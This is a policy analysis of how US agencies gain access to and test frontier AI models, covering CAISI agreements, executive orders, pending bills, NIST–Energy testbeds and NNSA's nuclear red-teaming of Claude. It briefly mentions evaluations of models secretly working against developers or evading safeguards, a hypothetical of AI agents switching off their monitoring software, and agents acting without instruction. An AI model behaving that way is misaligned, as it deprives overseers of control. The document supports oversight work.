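Developers often give the Center versions of their models with the safeguards removed. These safeguards include training that teaches a model to refuse and separate filters that block dangerous requests. If a model refuses to help break into a network, testers can use the version without safeguards to check whether it is capable of helping. If it is, only the safeguards prevent misuse, and testers can then measure how much effort it takes to get around them in the public version.

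Reasoning records are the text that many models write as they work through a problem, before answering. Companies often show customers only a summary. The full record can expose a misleading success, such as when a model passes a programming test by finding the answer key. A record with no sign of such problems is weaker evidence, because a model may not write down everything that influenced its answer.

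The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Developers guard them closely because anyone with a copy can run the model. Having the weights also lets government testers keep their questions secret. When testers use a company's servers, the company may be able to see the questions, which is a problem if they are classified or if the company could later train on them. A developer could instead install the model in a government facility without giving up control of the weights. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the Center began working in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential.

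Some private evaluators have received more access than the Center is publicly known to get. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organizations that study AI systems. Depending on the evaluation, they receive saved versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will use records of flagged behavior to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

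The Center could not answer these questions by sending prompts to a finished model. The private evaluators also depend on the company's consent. The Associated Press noted that AI companies can limit these evaluators' access or do without their evaluations.

### What the June order asks of developers

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second route to unreleased models. It gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company could use the framework to find out whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". If so, the company could give the government access and help choose "trusted partners", who would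 receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer planned to release the model to those partners. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described this as 30 days of access before public release, but the partners may receive a model well before the public does. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered the government three days would still be within the order's terms.

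An earlier outline of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology, which described the shorter period as more favorable to industry. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". If he is right, a company could release a better model before a 90-day test of its current one ended. Even 30 days is a lot to ask of a company releasing models that quickly, yet it may be too short for tests that require laboratory work or many human participants.

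The order covers less than the Center's agreements. Its tests concern "advanced cyber capabilities", so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not alone bring a model under the order. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark. NIST's director is one of several officials to be consulted, and the order does not mention the Center.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA would both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days, but the paper considers this manageable because the centers already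 have defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

It is also unclear whether developers will learn how their models performed. The order tells agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so agencies could withhold them. A company that volunteers for a test might reasonably expect to see the results, if only to fix any problems the test finds.

Early access is useful even without shared results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained that it gives agencies time to probe a model's offensive and defensive uses before the public gets it. The order rules out any mandatory license or preclearance, but TechTarget (2026) questioned whether the arrangement would be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or are bidding for government contracts.

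An official said the framework was final on 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reported that week that many details were confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published the framework more than a month later. Without the text, outsiders could not tell what companies had agreed to or whether the Center would run any of the tests.

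### Models that need no permission

The Center can test some models without the developer's agreement. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the Center can download them and run the models on its own computers. Its staff can retrain the models, remove their safeguards and test them for as long as they like. DeepSeek cannot insist on confidentiality or stop the Center from publishing its findings.

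The drawback is that the Center gets the model only when everyone else does. If the testers find something dangerous, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. The weights also come without the developer's internal records, so testers may not be able to work out why a model behaves as it does.

Speed therefore matters more than usual. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, and the Center and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of it the same month. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyber exploits, according to Khanna's letter. Such an assessment cannot delay a release, but it can warn companies deciding whether to install the model.

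As a result, the Center tells the public more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones. This is partly because the administration told the Center to assess rival countries' systems. But an American company that keeps its weights private can also set conditions on a test or refuse one, while DeepSeek cannot because its weights are public. That difference can affect comparisons between the Center's published reports, apart from any bias in which companies volunteer.

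### The confidentiality bargain in H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363 would offer developers legal protection in exchange for access. Under the bill's text before markup, information that a company gives the Center for its work would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the Center could not make it public without the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. The director could publish the Center's evaluations but would not have to.

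The Freedom of Information Act already protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but a company relying on that protection can't be sure a court will agree that, for example, a description of a safety failure qualifies. The bill would instead use the exemption for information that another statute specifically shields. A court would then mainly have to decide whether that statute covers the document, so the company's lawyers could be more certain whether a document is protected before handing it over.

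The bill protects information that companies provide, but not what the Center discovers, so a test score that the Center's staff calculated belongs to the Center. But a useful report must also state which version of the model they tested and which safeguards the developer had removed, and those facts may have come from the company. A company that disliked its results could refuse consent to publish those facts, leaving the Center with a score that readers could not interpret. The drafters could prevent this by listing facts that the Center may always publish, such as the model's name, the test dates and the kind of access.

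The publication clause has a smaller gap. It refers to the paragraph on the Center's general evaluations but not the one on tests under voluntary agreements. Most tests by agreement would probably fall under both paragraphs, because the general one also covers American frontier systems, but a cross-reference would remove any doubt that the clause applies to them.

The ban on regulatory use is broad. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 put a similar restriction on information that companies share about cyberattacks, but it allowed that information to be used in shaping rules on securing computer systems. H.R. 9363 had no such exception when the committee took it up. If a developer told the Center that its AI agents could switch off the software that monitors them, a state regulator could not use that disclosure against the company, although it could presumably use its own powers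 to obtain the same facts elsewhere.

The ban concerns regulation, so other parts of government could probably still use the information, for example when deciding whether to buy the model. The director could also share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries the bill classes as foreign adversaries.

Supporters of this protection have a good argument about incentives. A test with the safeguards removed may produce detailed records of a model helping to plan an attack. The company will not want those records to reach a plaintiff's lawyer or a competitor, and they should not be made public. If the Center passed what it learned to regulators, companies would soon offer it only the product any customer can buy. That would leave the Center knowing less without making regulators any better informed.

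But secrecy also keeps findings from people who could act on them. If a developer releases a model despite a worrying result, a hospital choosing software cannot learn of the problem unless the Center decides to publish it. A state that requires developers to manage serious risks also cannot use the company's disclosures to check whether the company has complied. Amos Toh, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that officials' decisions about model safety are "of immense public consequence" and need a public explanation.

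The incentive argument for confidentiality is much stronger for a company's documents than for the Center's conclusions. Congress could keep the documents confidential and still require the Center to publish a short summary of each test within a fixed period after the model's release. It could also let the Center alert the relevant regulator to an immediate danger. Some companies would object to either change, but they would know the terms before agreeing to a test.

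### The halt in published evaluations

Events in 2026 showed how much depends on discretion over what the Center publishes. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the Center. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that the Center had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the Center publish "to the extent possible". The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, after Budd's letter.

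Budd supported the classified cyber tests under the June order and praised the NSA's expertise. He also argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the Center's published work on DeepSeek helps American businesses avoid unsafe products. He wanted the NSA and the Center to work together.

Khanna's narrower letter in August cited reports that the Center's latest published assessments had dropped the question of whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. The administration had told the Center in its AI Action Plan to study this question and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna also asked Lutnick to justify the reported blocking of assessment reports and to reply by 1 September.

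The halt was not complete. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July, after the first reports of the halt, and the Center continued to publish guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The practices include sharing information about such incidents and near-misses with the Center and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In November the Associated Press was still reporting that the Center had stopped publishing its research.

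H.R. 9363 would not have prevented any of this, because it leaves publication to the director. Budd and Khanna belong to different parties and had different complaints, so a sponsor who wanted to add a publication requirement might find support in both parties.

### Asking developers about AI that builds AI

A newer bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the Center ask for information from the deepest level of access. Representatives George Whitesides, the California Democrat who had amended H.R. 9363, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced it in late August. The bill concerns the use of AI systems to develop their successors. Whitesides fears that in this process "small glitches can snowball into major security risks fast", MeriTalk reported.

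The bill would direct the Center to track how well AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. When a developer takes part in government testing, evaluators could request its internal figures on AI-assisted development, including estimates of how much work AI systems complete without human review and the methods behind those estimates. Evaluators would need the methods to compare companies' percentages, because one company might count lines of code while another counts finished experiments.

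Even with full access to a model, evaluators cannot get these figures by testing it. A test can show that a model is able to run an experiment unaided, but only the company knows how often it lets the model do so. The bill also requires federal pre-deployment evaluations to test whether a frontier model can do AI research by itself.

Harrigan's office said that participation would remain voluntary and that the bill would create no new regulatory mandates for companies. The Center can already ask a developer for internal figures, so the bill would mainly give that request the backing of an act of Congress. The compulsory research test is a bigger change, but it would bind only the Center. It might also discourage a developer who would welcome a cybersecurity test but does not want the government measuring how well its model can do the jobs of the company's own researchers.

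## Dividing the work between NIST and the Energy Department

Several bills would have NIST and the Energy Department test AI systems together, because testers need the expertise to judge a model's answers as well as access to the model. Many of the people who can judge answers about nuclear weapons work at the department's laboratories.

In 2023 Senator Luján's office argued in *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* that NIST knew how to manage AI risks, while only the Energy Department had the computing and data to build and test advanced systems. Computing is the weaker reason to involve the department, because testing a finished model usually takes far less computing than training it, and developers can run their models for testers on their own servers. NIST would find it much harder to replace the classified facilities and weapons experts at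 the department's laboratories.

The laboratories also benefit from NIST's daily experience in designing and documenting tests. A weapons physicist can recognize a dangerous answer, but a test also requires deciding how many times to ask the question, how to compare the model with a textbook or a search engine, and how to describe the method so that another laboratory can get the same result.

### The TEST AI Act

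Luján's bill has changed substantially since he introduced it. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023) would have rewritten the testbed clause in section 22A, NIST's existing AI statute, so that NIST would build testbeds to study safeguards, misuse and the ways AI systems fail. A memorandum between the Commerce and Energy departments would have given NIST and other agencies access to the Energy Department's staff and facilities, partly for annual assessments of how people might misuse AI. The bill set no deadlines.

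In 2024 Luján and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, proposed replacing this with a pilot program. The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2024* (2024) dropped the annual assessments and the references to federal oversight of AI. It would also have repealed the testbed clause in section 22A, so NIST could have had no specific duty to build AI testbeds once the pilot ended after seven years. The Senate Commerce Committee sent an amended version to the floor on 17 December 2024, less than three weeks before the Congress ended.

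The latest version, the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), is mainly about measurement.

| Choice | 2023 bill | 2024 committee text | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | NIST, coordinating with Energy | NIST and Energy jointly | NIST, coordinating with Energy |
| Systems | AI systems in general | Mainly those that federal agencies use or may use | Those that federal agencies use |
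| Weapons of mass destruction | A main concern in preventing misuse | An example of a national security risk | No mention |
| Classified testbed | If necessary | If necessary | No mention |
| Access to Energy's resources | As necessary | As necessary | As necessary, with the Energy Secretary deciding |
| Expiry | None | 7 years | None |

Under the 2025 bill, NIST would run a pilot to find out whether testbeds are a good way to develop "measurement standards" for AI systems. The bill does not define the phrase, which presumably means agreed ways of measuring qualities such as reliability, so that two agencies testing the same system get comparable results.

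The departments would have to sign a memorandum within 180 days of enactment and reassess it every two years. Within 90 days of the signing, the Commerce Secretary would set up a working group of at most ten people. The Commerce and Energy Secretaries and NIST's director, or their designees, would choose the other members from companies and universities. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not serve.

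The working group would have a year to write a strategy, which the Commerce Secretary would publish online. The strategy would have to identify the standards that agencies need for reliability, capability, security, privacy and four other subjects. It would also set out which systems the standards should cover first and how to judge the pilot. Within two years of enactment, NIST would build testbeds that follow the strategy and use them to demonstrate the standards.

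If everyone uses all the time these deadlines allow, the strategy will arrive 635 days after enactment, leaving NIST only 95 days to build the testbeds. NIST could start earlier, but it would have to guess what the strategy will require. Congress could avoid this problem by counting the testbed deadline from the strategy's publication.

NIST would also have to report to Congress on what it found, what money and staff it needs, and whether the law should change. The report would be due 180 days after NIST completes its first demonstration, so NIST would not have to report if it never completed one.

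The 2025 version gives the Energy Secretary a new power to decide what access is necessary. This protects the laboratories' own work from other agencies' requests, but it also means the Secretary could sign the memorandum, refuse NIST computer time and still comply with the law.

### How much the Act would do about frontier models

The Durbin-Luján bill would require NIST and the Energy Department to cooperate on measurement standards. It would not require them to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities or help them get a model before its release. The press release from Senator Durbin's office, *Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing* (2025), accurately described the bill as a way to make AI systems in federal agencies trustworthy, secure and objective, but overstated its effect by claiming that it would codify the two agencies' ongoing work evaluating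 AI models.

The two kinds of testing overlap because agencies use products built on frontier models. Suppose a veterans' hospital uses such a product to summarize medical records. Under the bill, NIST might develop a way to measure how often the summaries leave out an allergy. The Center would want to know whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, which a test for missing allergies would not show.

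Some methods would be useful for both purposes. The bill's list of subjects includes how readily a system leaks data, and a good test for that should also work on an unreleased model. The list also includes "capability", so the working group could include dangerous capabilities. But the group would advise on systems that agencies already use, and some of its members would come from the companies that sell them. A sponsor who wants tests for weapons risks should restore that subject from the earlier versions.

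### Joint testbeds with more partners

The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) and Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), have nearly identical testbed provisions that explicitly cover dangerous capabilities. Within a year of enactment, the head of NIST and the Energy Secretary would jointly establish a testbed program that gives priority to security risks such as autonomous cyberattacks by AI systems and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They could use classified testbeds at the laboratories if necessary. They would also have to consider whether their tests suit models trained mainly on genetic sequences, which could help someone design a pathogen.

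Both texts bring in the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and runs the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a program that gives researchers computing power and data. Companies of any size could join as partners, and developers could volunteer their general-purpose models for testing. Another aim is to encourage independent AI testing organizations. NIST and the laboratories would then have more sources of expertise, but also more partners to manage.

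After three years, the two agencies would evaluate how well the program had encouraged partnerships and the use of AI. This is a poor way to judge it, because neither measure would show whether the tests had found or missed dangerous capabilities.

S. 3952, the Senate bill, also has a confidentiality rule that could keep the laboratories from doing their part. Only the company and NIST could see information that the company considers confidential. Read literally, the rule would exclude the Energy Department's testers from a program that their Secretary is supposed to run jointly. The House draft fixes this by giving the program's personnel access.

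### What the 2024 memorandum settled

NIST and the Energy Department had signed an agreement by late August 2024, without waiting for a new law. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) divides the testing between them by threat.

| Threat | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy leads | Energy leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads; Energy also tests | Energy tests |
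| Cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of human control | Commerce leads | No department named |

Under the memorandum, Commerce also negotiates with developers for access on behalf of both departments, so companies do not receive two sets of requests. A White House memorandum that October reinforced this role by making the Center the government's main contact for AI developers (Fenwick, *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness*, 2024). The June 2026 executive order has since opened a separate route through the NSA and other agencies.

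The memorandum lasts five years and creates no legally binding obligations. Either department can withdraw with 30 days' notice. Each pays its own costs, and the Energy Department promises only its "best effort" to meet requests for computer time. Such terms are common in agreements between agencies. The TEST AI Act would not necessarily lead to better ones, because it would leave most of the memorandum's content to the same two departments.

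Biden's 2023 executive order is part of the memorandum's background, but the departments signed the memorandum under their existing statutory powers. Trump's revocation of the order therefore did not cancel the memorandum, and neither department seems to have announced a withdrawal.

Neither agency seems to have published a test result that it attributes to the memorandum. Some results would be classified, so the two may have done useful work that outsiders can't see, but sponsors who want to show that the partnership works have little public evidence. The agencies' more visible recent cooperation is on using AI rather than testing it. In August 2026, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, an Energy-led program to speed up scientific research with AI, through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

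### The interagency taskforce

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the Center chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it announced in November 2024. The first members were the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Homeland Security Department and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop new tests, assess national security risks together, and attack models in joint exercises to find weaknesses.

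The taskforce survived the change of administration and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, which suggests that agencies find it useful, or at least don't want to be left out. Its role in testing is less clear. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* described it as a new body that would evaluate developers' models before release, although it was then about 18 months old. NIST has described it as a way for government evaluators to give feedback, which could involve much less than testing models. The taskforce does not seem to have published a test or a risk assessment under its own name.

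A taskforce lets the Center draw on experts it could not afford to hire. But the Center is a small office chairing a group that includes much larger departments, and it can't order their staff to finish a test before a developer's release date.

### Where joint work can break down

Neither S. 3952 nor the House draft explains what happens if NIST and the Energy Department disagree. The Energy Secretary, a cabinet member with 17 laboratories, would run the testbed program jointly with the head of NIST, an under secretary in another department. If NIST concluded that a model was dangerous and a laboratory considered the test inconclusive, nobody would have clear authority to decide what to tell the developer. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) mistakenly listed NSF's director among the officials in charge, though the draft gives NSF only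 a coordinating role. Congress could follow the memorandum and name a lead agency for each threat, filling the gap on classified cyber tests.

Congress could also put one department in charge of testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Energy Secretary set up a program within 90 days to offer standardized and classified tests (AGORA, 2025). This approach would settle who leads, but the program would still need NIST's help, or similar expertise of its own, to develop methods that industry accepts.

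Security clearances could be a problem whichever agency leads. The memorandum allows the Energy Department to brief Commerce staff on classified results if they have the right clearance and need the information, but a clearance from another agency does not automatically give access to nuclear weapons data. If the Center had too few cleared staff, it would have to relay conclusions it couldn't check. A developer's engineers might learn only that their model had failed, not which answers were dangerous. The testbed provisions in S. 3952 and the House draft don't mention clearances. A sponsor could require the Energy Department to process clearances for a minimum number of the Center's staff each year.

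The two texts would also require NIST to pay for the laboratory resources it uses. That is fair to the laboratories, whose scientists have other work, but it would strain the Center's small budget. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Representative Obernolte's office confirms that the House draft would let the Commerce Secretary waive payment, so the department that owed the money could decide not to pay. S. 3952 gives the power to "the Secretary" without saying which one. Both texts also say that nothing in them lets the Commerce Secretary use the Energy Department's money. If Commerce waived a payment, the Energy Department would have to cover the cost, which this provision seems to rule out. Giving the waiver power to the Energy Secretary would resolve the conflict.

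The agencies could also duplicate each other's work. In April 2026 the Energy Department announced an AI testbed it had developed with Lawrence Livermore for utilities, their suppliers and researchers. Users upload a model and measure how easily an attacker can manipulate it or make it leak information, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The TEST AI Act also covers data leakage, so its working group could spend a year planning how to measure leakage when users of the testbed can already do so.

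S. 3952 and the House draft go too far in trying to prevent duplicated work. Both would require the Commerce Secretary to ensure "no duplication" of work by the national laboratories or industry. Developers test their own models, so an independent check usually repeats some of their work. In S. 3952 the rule applies even to the Center, because the section that establishes it is in the same subtitle. H.R. 9363 has a more sensible rule for overlap within NIST, which bars only unnecessary duplication. Both testbed texts let the agencies build on existing programs, which should save time and money, but officials could also use that permission to meet the one-year deadline by relabeling a program they already run.

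## Using the national laboratories as testers

The Department of Energy AI Act would have given the national laboratories their own program for assessing AI risks. Senators Joe Manchin, a West Virginia independent who chaired the Senate energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced it in July 2024. The Energy Secretary would have had to consult the Commerce Secretary and four defense, homeland security and intelligence officials, but NIST would not have helped run the program.

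Testing was a small part of the bill. Manchin and Murkowski mainly wanted the department to build AI and use it for science, energy and national security.

### What the bill proposed

Most of the bill concerned the Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) program. The Energy Department was already promoting the idea. According to Utility Dive, it had published a road map for building what it hoped would be the world's most powerful scientific AI systems. The sponsors argued that using the existing laboratories would be faster and cheaper than starting from scratch, as FedScoop's *Energy Department's national labs get AI boost in bipartisan Senate bill* reported.

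The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have required the Secretary of Energy to set up the FASST program within 180 days of enactment. The program would have collected scientific data for training AI models, built computers to train them on, developed the models, and adapted them to particular problems. Laboratories would have competed to run at least eight AI research centers, each with a technical goal to reach within seven years.

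One of the bill's two main provisions on testing would have required the department to build testbeds for "new software, hardware, algorithms, and other AI-based technologies". A new chip or a program that forecasts electricity demand would have qualified, so the department could have met this requirement without testing a frontier model.

Under the other provision, the risk program, the Secretary would evaluate and reduce the safety and security risks of AI systems and write a taxonomy covering at least seven of those risks. Several concerned misuse, such as whether a system could generate classified information, help someone develop a nuclear weapon, or write malware that threatens critical infrastructure. The list also included systems that deceive their operators or act on their own in ways that conflict with human intentions. H.R. 9363 does not require the Center to study that kind of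 failure.

The Senate bill's risk program lacked a deadline for the taxonomy, a requirement that the Secretary publish it, and a process for obtaining a company's model before release. The Secretary could have negotiated access under a general clause on partnerships with companies. Congress would have learned of the program's findings through an annual report.

The drafters also made an odd mistake in defining "foundation model". A model met their definition only if it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's 2023 executive order had used almost the same words to single out models that needed extra scrutiny. But the bill told the department to develop "best-in-class AI foundation models" for open science. Read literally, the bill would have required the laboratories to build models that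 were good at dangerous tasks or could easily be made so.

### The $2.4 billion

The bill as introduced authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. This was only an authorization, although Utility Dive called it an "annual appropriation".

The bill did not reserve any of its $2.4 billion a year for testing. The eight research centers would each receive at least $30 million a year, or $240 million together, and at least another $240 million would go to education and training. That would leave up to $1.92 billion a year for everything else.

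The bill's list of 18 tasks for FASST's four main parts allows a rough estimate of testing's share. One task is to build testbeds, and another is to research AI risks, including alignment, the effort to make systems behave as people intend. If the department had divided the remaining money equally among the 18 tasks, these two would have received about $213 million a year, before anything was set aside for the risk program. The real figure would probably have been lower, because some of the other tasks involved buying supercomputers. Even 5% of the total, $120 million, would have been 12 times what the Center received in fiscal 2026. But the Secretary could have complied with the bill while spending almost nothing on testing.

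The sponsors, Manchin and Murkowski, later removed the $2.4 billion in a proposed replacement text, the amendment to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The energy committee approved a substitute on 19 November 2024. The committee's version dropped the annual sum, the minimum funding for each research center and the share set aside for training, but kept the centers and a requirement to hire and train at least 500 researchers. It authorized only an unspecified amount for screening foreign visitors to the laboratories, beginning with fiscal 2024, which had already ended.

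The committee kept the testing provisions, extended the testbeds to technologies closer to practical use, and added two risks to the taxonomy, one of them a system's vulnerability to data theft. It approved the duties but not the $2.4 billion a year in funding, which limits the bill's value as a precedent for that spending.

A more modest companion bill in the House, H.R. 9671, would have provided $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). A House committee approved it by voice vote a week after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). On 21 November, the Senate bill went onto the calendar for a floor vote, and FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) shows no action after that. Both bills lapsed in January 2025, when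 Manchin also left the Senate.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump took up much of the same plan in an executive order of 24 November 2025, which launched the Genesis Mission. The mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order directs the Energy Secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that connects supercomputers, AI models, scientific data and laboratory equipment. According to the University of Washington's *WH Launches Genesis Mission for AI* (2025), the platform includes "closed-loop" experimentation, in which a model proposes an experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the model uses the results to choose the next one.

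The Energy Secretary had 90 days to identify the computing resources and 120 days to identify the first data and models, according to PolicyRisk's *President Unleashes AI 'Genesis Mission' for Science Revolution*. The order's last deadline, at 270 days, was 21 August 2026, for demonstrating an early working version of the platform. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gives general leadership of the mission to the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and operation of the platform to the Energy Secretary.

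| Subject | Department of Energy AI Act | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Bill that lapsed in January 2025 | Executive order |
| Computing | New AI hardware and supercomputers | A platform linking existing and new machines |
| Models | Leading general models, then specialized versions | Models for particular sciences |
| Laboratories | At least eight AI research centers | Shared platform and automated experiments |
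| AI risks | Evaluation program and taxonomy | No equivalent program apparent |
| Money | $2.4 billion a year as introduced; no figure in the committee's version | None of its own |

An executive order can't appropriate money, so the Department of Energy has used its existing budget and looked for partners. In March 2026 it offered $293 million to research teams that would apply AI to 26 scientific and technical challenges. By July, its partners had committed more than $800 million, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

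The order differs from the Senate bill most in having no risk program. It concerns the use of AI in research and does not appear to direct the laboratories to test commercial models for dangerous abilities. The closest the mission comes to testing is a testbed at Lawrence Livermore for companies that run the power grid. *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) described it as advancing the Genesis Mission. But users have to upload the model, and most American frontier models are available only through their developers' servers, so a utility would usually have no copy to upload.

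NIST's August 2026 agreement with the Energy Department did not fill this gap. NIST signed it with the department's Office of Science, which funds civilian research, and it covers fields such as biotechnology, quantum science and the design of new materials. A different branch, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), handles the department's nuclear weapons work.

NIST's first contributions are two two-year projects that it runs with MITRE, a nonprofit that manages research centers for the government. One uses AI to improve manufacturing, starting with drones, and aims to increase production capacity tenfold. The other is developing AI agents that detect cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water treatment plants and repair the damage. NIST did not mention the Center or evaluating frontier models when it announced the agreement. For those evaluations, the two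 departments still seem to rely on their 2024 memorandum, which puts the Energy Department in charge of testing models for nuclear risks.

### Testing for help with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a risk that the laboratories can test for and almost nobody else can. The government treats information about weapon design as classified from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person has never seen a secret document. A private tester who wrote a hard question and a correct answer could therefore create classified information. Biological weapons are different because scientists publish much of the relevant research and companies can hire people who understand it.

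NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that November. Its specialists tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone develop a weapon, a method called red-teaming. They later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before. Amazon Web Services, which already worked with Anthropic, helped prepare Claude for government use.

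The pilot was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found, though it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations. The public therefore does not know how many questions NNSA asked, or whether Claude gave more help than a textbook or search engine would have.

The partnership did produce one result that the public can examine. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into the two groups, and began running it on some conversations with Claude.

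NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial examples. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts based on samples from NNSA and ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the results were right. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and sorted 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

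These figures are only weak evidence that the classifier rarely raises false alarms. Its only mistakes were missed harmful prompts. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, or 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the set must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless conversations could still classify all 80 correctly.

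In real use, most conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than genuine warnings. After Anthropic deployed the classifier, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own staff, who did not know it was running.

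Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the effort "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude had not been trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier had nothing to protect. She is right that a model cannot recite a document that was not in its training data, but it might still combine published facts in a useful way or help with a difficult calculation. Someone with access to the secrets would have to judge how close its answers came to them. NNSA's red-teaming results, which remain secret, might settle the argument.

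On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Energy Department said it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). There seems to be no public account of whether NNSA's tests continued.

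An agency can refuse to buy a developer's products and still test them. But testers have to run a model to evaluate it, so a cautious official might treat a ban on using the products as a ban on testing them. That would be a bad outcome, because the government has more reason to test a model when it distrusts the company that made it. A bill's sponsor could prevent this by exempting evaluations from any such ban.

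### Whether the laboratories should be the testers

The nuclear tests show that some of this work has to happen at the laboratories or with their staff, but not that the laboratories should lead on other risks. The Center's agreements also allow classified tests, so the laboratories' advantage is their weapons experts rather than their secure rooms. The NSA has comparable experts on cyberattacks, and the Center has publicly tested more frontier models than any laboratory has.

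The laboratories' supercomputers are most useful for testing models that anyone can download. Staff could run a downloaded Chinese model on a classified machine and ask it about weapons without their questions leaving the building. For a closed American model, the developer would first have to agree to install a copy, as Anthropic evidently did.

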